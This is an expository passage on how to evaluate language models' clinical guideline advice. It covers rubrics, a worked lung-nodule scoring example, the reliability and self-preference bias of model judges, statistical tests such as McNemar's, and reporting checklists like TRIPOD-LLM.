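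It makes sense to score five parts of guideline advice separately: whether the guideline applies, the recommended test, the follow-up interval, any conditions, and how the answer handles uncertainty. Here is an invented case.

> A 52-year-old man had a CT after a fall. He has no known cancer or immune problem. The CT shows a single solid lung nodule with smooth margins and an average diameter of 7 mm. His smoking history is not stated.

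The Fleischner guidelines recommend a CT at 6 to 12 months for a nodule like this, and the patient's risk affects only the recommendation about a second follow-up CT.

| Part | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Says that Fleischner applies and why | Applies it without a reason | Uses the wrong guideline |
| Test | Chest CT | "Repeat imaging" | An unsuitable test, such as an X-ray |
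| First interval | Any time or range within 6–12 months | A range that partly overlaps, such as 3–6 months | No interval, or one outside the range |
| Conditions | Second CT at 18–24 months, optional if low-risk | A later scan, but without its timing or the effect of risk | No later scan |
| Uncertainty | Notes that his risk is unclear and that it affects only the second scan | Notes the missing history but not its effect | Assumes a risk level without saying so |

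An answer also fails outright if it advises no follow-up, delays the first CT to 18 months or later, or recommends immediate surgery. Clinicians would have to agree on these limits before the test.

An unsafe answer must fail outright because good marks elsewhere can hide dangerous advice. Suppose a model correctly explains why Fleischner applies, recommends a chest CT at 24 months, and adds that the patient's unknown smoking history affects only whether he needs another scan later. The answer would get 2 points each for applicability, test and uncertainty, and 1 for conditions. Its total of 7 out of 10 looks respectable, but the patient would wait two years for his first scan. The study should score this answer as 0 and publish the number of unsafe answers separately from the average.

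In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of advice on low back pain, five experts coded each recommendation as supported by guidelines, opposed by them or not mentioned in them. They separately counted "serious errors" that could kill a patient or cause permanent loss of function. The researchers had asked the models to put one recommendation in each bullet point, which made the answers easier to divide up.

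A model should get credit for requesting missing information when it could change the advice. In the example, smoking history affects only the second scan, so an answer that asks about it and recommends nothing should lose the marks for test and interval. If the report omitted the man's age and cancer history, a model that asked for them before giving an interval should get full marks, since Fleischner might not apply. The evaluation should also include complete reports and count needless requests, because otherwise a model that always asked for more information would score too high.

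### Expert rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for marking one case, usually with a weight for each. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) asked 20 clinicians to write rubrics for 823 cases, to mark notes that an AI system had written from recorded consultations. A model then scored how fully each note met each criterion, from 0 to 1. Several of the researchers work for Canvas Medical, which makes the note-writing system.

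```
score = 100 × sum of (weight × how fully the note met the criterion)
            / sum of weights
```

Before using a rubric, the researchers tested it on the notes that its author had picked as the best and worst for that case. The model scored both notes three times, and the rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. Just over half of the 5,797 rubrics passed (3,060), and the researchers used 1,646 of them. So even an experienced clinician's first attempt at a rubric may not capture what the clinician values. A similar check would be easy for nodule advice: a panel could write one safe and one unsafe answer for each case and confirm that the rubric scores the safe one higher.

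The score is a weighted average, so it has the weakness described above. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) shows how misleading an average can be. It tested GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five difficult clinical scenarios with 184 criteria, weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). The models met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. All three missed the same 55 of the 108 critical criteria.

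Ismail and colleagues overstate this slightly when they call it an inversion of clinical priorities. Only ten criteria were trivial, and the models did about as badly on criteria of weight 3 or 4 as on the critical ones. The researchers also kept only scenarios on which the models averaged below 60%, and one obstetric case produced 33 of the 55 universal failures. Still, a rubric with many easy points for style would have made these answers look much better than they were.

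Penalizing wrong statements helps, but it doesn't catch every error. For *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026), cancer specialists in training wrote 3,130 criteria for 282 real questions about pancreatic cancer. Some of the criteria deducted points for misleading content. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, 82.3%, but made factual errors more often than the other GPT-family models. A rubric can penalize only the mistakes its writers anticipated, so the researchers checked factual claims separately.

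Language models can also write rubrics, which Shah and colleagues estimate costs about a thousand times less than having clinicians write them. In their later experiments, model-written and clinician-written rubrics agreed on the ranking of notes about as well as two clinicians' rubrics did. This was partly because most notes by then scored near 100%, which left little to rank and lowered the clinicians' agreement. Zhao and colleagues found that model-written rubrics ranked models in roughly the same order but raised their scores by an average of 17.9 points. Such rubrics may therefore be good enough for choosing between models, but not for deciding whether a model is safe to use.

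### Using models as judges

Software can compare categories, but scoring free-text recommendations requires reading them, and many studies now use another language model to do this. Its scores are useful only if they agree with clinicians' scores, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

In some studies, a model judge agreed with experts as well as the experts agreed with each other. On 424 criteria in *PanCanBench*, the average kappa between GPT-5 and two specialists was 0.53, and the specialists' kappa with each other was 0.52. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used a jury of several models. The jury's scores for diagnoses correlated at 0.68 with the original expert panel's, compared with 0.40 for a second human panel's scores. For safety, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.29. However, the second human panel scored only 30 cases, while the jury scored 300.

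Buckley and colleagues compared eight models with doctors on five clinical marking tasks, and no model matched the doctors' agreement with each other on all five. On one task with a 19-point scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same score as the doctors for 68% of answers, compared with 30% for GPT-5 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.6. On decisions about patient management, which are closest to follow-up advice, the best model agreed with doctors 84% of the time, while doctors agreed with each other 95% of the time.

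Model judges can also be biased towards their own answers. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) found that model judges generally agreed with specialists on which system was best but not on the order of the others. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings correlated slightly negatively with the specialists' (−0.20). A jury of models raised the correlation only to −0.07. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic sign of this bias in three other models, so researchers need to check for it each time.

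Leniency about missing information is especially concerning for guideline advice. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four model judges with two independent clinicians on 50 answers, and all four accepted more answers as appropriate than the stricter clinician did. The clinicians agreed only moderately (kappa 0.47, AC1 0.50), so part of the problem is that nobody has clearly defined an appropriate answer when facts are missing. A written rule, such as the uncertainty row in the nodule rubric, should help both people and models.

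*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities and Anatomies* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on comparing a draft radiology report with a reference report. The models' scores correlated only modestly with radiologists' scores, and the models tended to miscount errors such as omissions. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. With one prompt, Claude Opus's correlation with radiologists fell from 0.45 at the low reasoning setting to 0.20 at the high one.

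A small amount of training can help. Buckley and colleagues trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 2 to 46 cases per task, and its agreement with doctors rose by 4 to 15 percentage points. Putting examples in the prompt instead gave inconsistent results.

High agreement needs the same scrutiny as high accuracy. Ismail and colleagues' three model judges matched the expert on 92.8% to 94.6% of 552 decisions. The expert had marked 62% of the criteria as not met, so a judge that always answered "not met" would have matched on 62%. The expert also reconsidered any decision that at least two judges disputed. If the researchers calculated agreement after this step, some of the agreement came from the expert changing decisions to match the judges.

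*ClinConsensus* (2026) reports macro F1 because it gives equal weight to the criteria an answer met and those it missed. On 82,500 decisions, a judge model trained for the task averaged 0.83 when compared with two groups of doctors. GPT-5.1 with a strict prompt averaged 0.76, slightly below an 8-billion-parameter model that had not been trained for the task.

Researchers should set a standard for a model judge before using it. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians marked 159 answers, and the researchers compared each physician with a reference based on the other two. They accepted the model judge if its macro F1 was no lower than the physicians' lower quartile, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. The comparison with individual physicians is sensible, but a small sample makes the second condition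 easier to meet because it widens the interval.

Checking the judge on each part of the rubric is also safer, because a judge of nodule advice might be excellent at reading intervals and poor at recognizing a justified request for information. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, calibrated their judge criterion by criterion on 110 cases that doctors had rated, and kept another 190 for the test. If the model has to give the test and interval in fixed fields, ordinary software can mark those parts and leave the rest to the judge.

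### Repeated runs, confidence intervals and paired tests

A model's answers can vary between runs, so a single run may overstate or understate its accuracy. Researchers can run each report several times, but they then have to combine the answers. If a model has an independent 70% chance of being right on each of three runs, its average accuracy is 70%, a majority vote is right 78% of the time, and at least one answer is right 97% of the time. The last figure is of little use to a doctor, who wouldn't know which answer was right.

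Repeated runs measure how consistent a model's answers are, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Running 100 reports five times gives 500 answers about the same 100 reports, and treating them as 500 separate cases would make the result look too precise.

A 95% confidence interval shows how much uncertainty comes from the number of reports. For 90 correct answers out of 100, it runs from about 83% to 94%. The interval for a single category is wider because there are fewer reports. Model A found 20 of 30 high-risk cases, which gives an interval of 49% to 81% for recall. Model B found all 30, and its interval still extends down to 89%.

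Researchers often use the bootstrap to estimate how much measures such as kappa vary. They repeatedly draw a random sample of the same size from the test cases, allowing repeats, and recalculate the measure each time. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026) used 1,000 such samples and reported a kappa of 0.62 between individual radiologists and the majority, with an interval of 0.59 to 0.65. For one finding, hiatal hernia, kappa was 0.81, with a wider interval of 0.69 to 0.90.

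A paired test, such as McNemar's, is the right way to compare two models that classify the same reports. McNemar's test uses only the reports that one model got right and the other got wrong.

```
McNemar's statistic = (b - c)² / (b + c)
b = reports that only the first model got right
c = reports that only the second model got right
```

Suppose model A is right on six more reports than model B. If A was right on six reports that B got wrong, and B was right on none that A got wrong, an exact McNemar test gives p = 0.03, which most researchers would call significant. If only A was right on 16 reports and only B was right on 10, A still leads by six, but p is 0.33.

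Across all the reports, models A and B were each right alone 10 times (b = c = 10), so the test shows no difference. On the 30 high-risk reports, model B was right alone ten times and model A never was, which gives a p-value of 0.002. Because a test on all the reports can miss a difference like this, researchers should plan the comparison of high-risk cases before they see the results. Comparing many models can also produce false positives. Ten models make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still differ "significantly" at the usual 5% level.

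### Reporting guidelines

Two checklists cover most of what a reader needs to judge such a study. One of them, MI-CLEAR-LLM, is specific to the accuracy of language models in healthcare. Park, Suh and colleagues (2025) updated it in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* with eight groups of items: the model, how the researchers accessed it, the input data, any adaptation, how they developed the prompt, how they submitted it, how they handled random variation, and whether the test data were independent.

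Park, Suh and colleagues cite work by Lee and Shin in which "Calculate the LI-RADS category" and "Determine the LI-RADS category" led to substantially different outputs for the same liver-imaging task. They also warn that earlier questions in a chat session can influence later answers, so each report should go to the model in a separate session. People who have already seen the test reports may unintentionally tailor the prompt to them.

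TRIPOD-LLM is broader, with 19 main items and 50 subitems. In *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to explain how their measures relate to the intended use, how they handled missing data, who judged the answers, and how often the judges agreed. Researchers who followed the first of these items in a CAD-RADS study would have to explain why exact-match accuracy matters to patients. Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and Kocak (2026) have since added REFINE, a consensus standard for medical language models that also covers imaging.

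Most radiology studies have fallen well short of these standards. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies in the field of radiology* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 studies published by the end of 2024. Only 28% reported the exact model version, 41% the full prompts, and 23% the number of runs per question. Of the 82 studies that compared three or more readers or models, 15 adjusted their p-values for the number of comparisons.

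The share of studies that reported their full prompts fell from 52% before the TRIPOD-LLM checklist first appeared online in July 2024 to 30% afterwards. Many of the later studies were probably already under way by then, so the drop doesn't show that the checklist failed. Without the full prompt, readers can't tell whether a model that got CAD-RADS 4B wrong had been given the rule.
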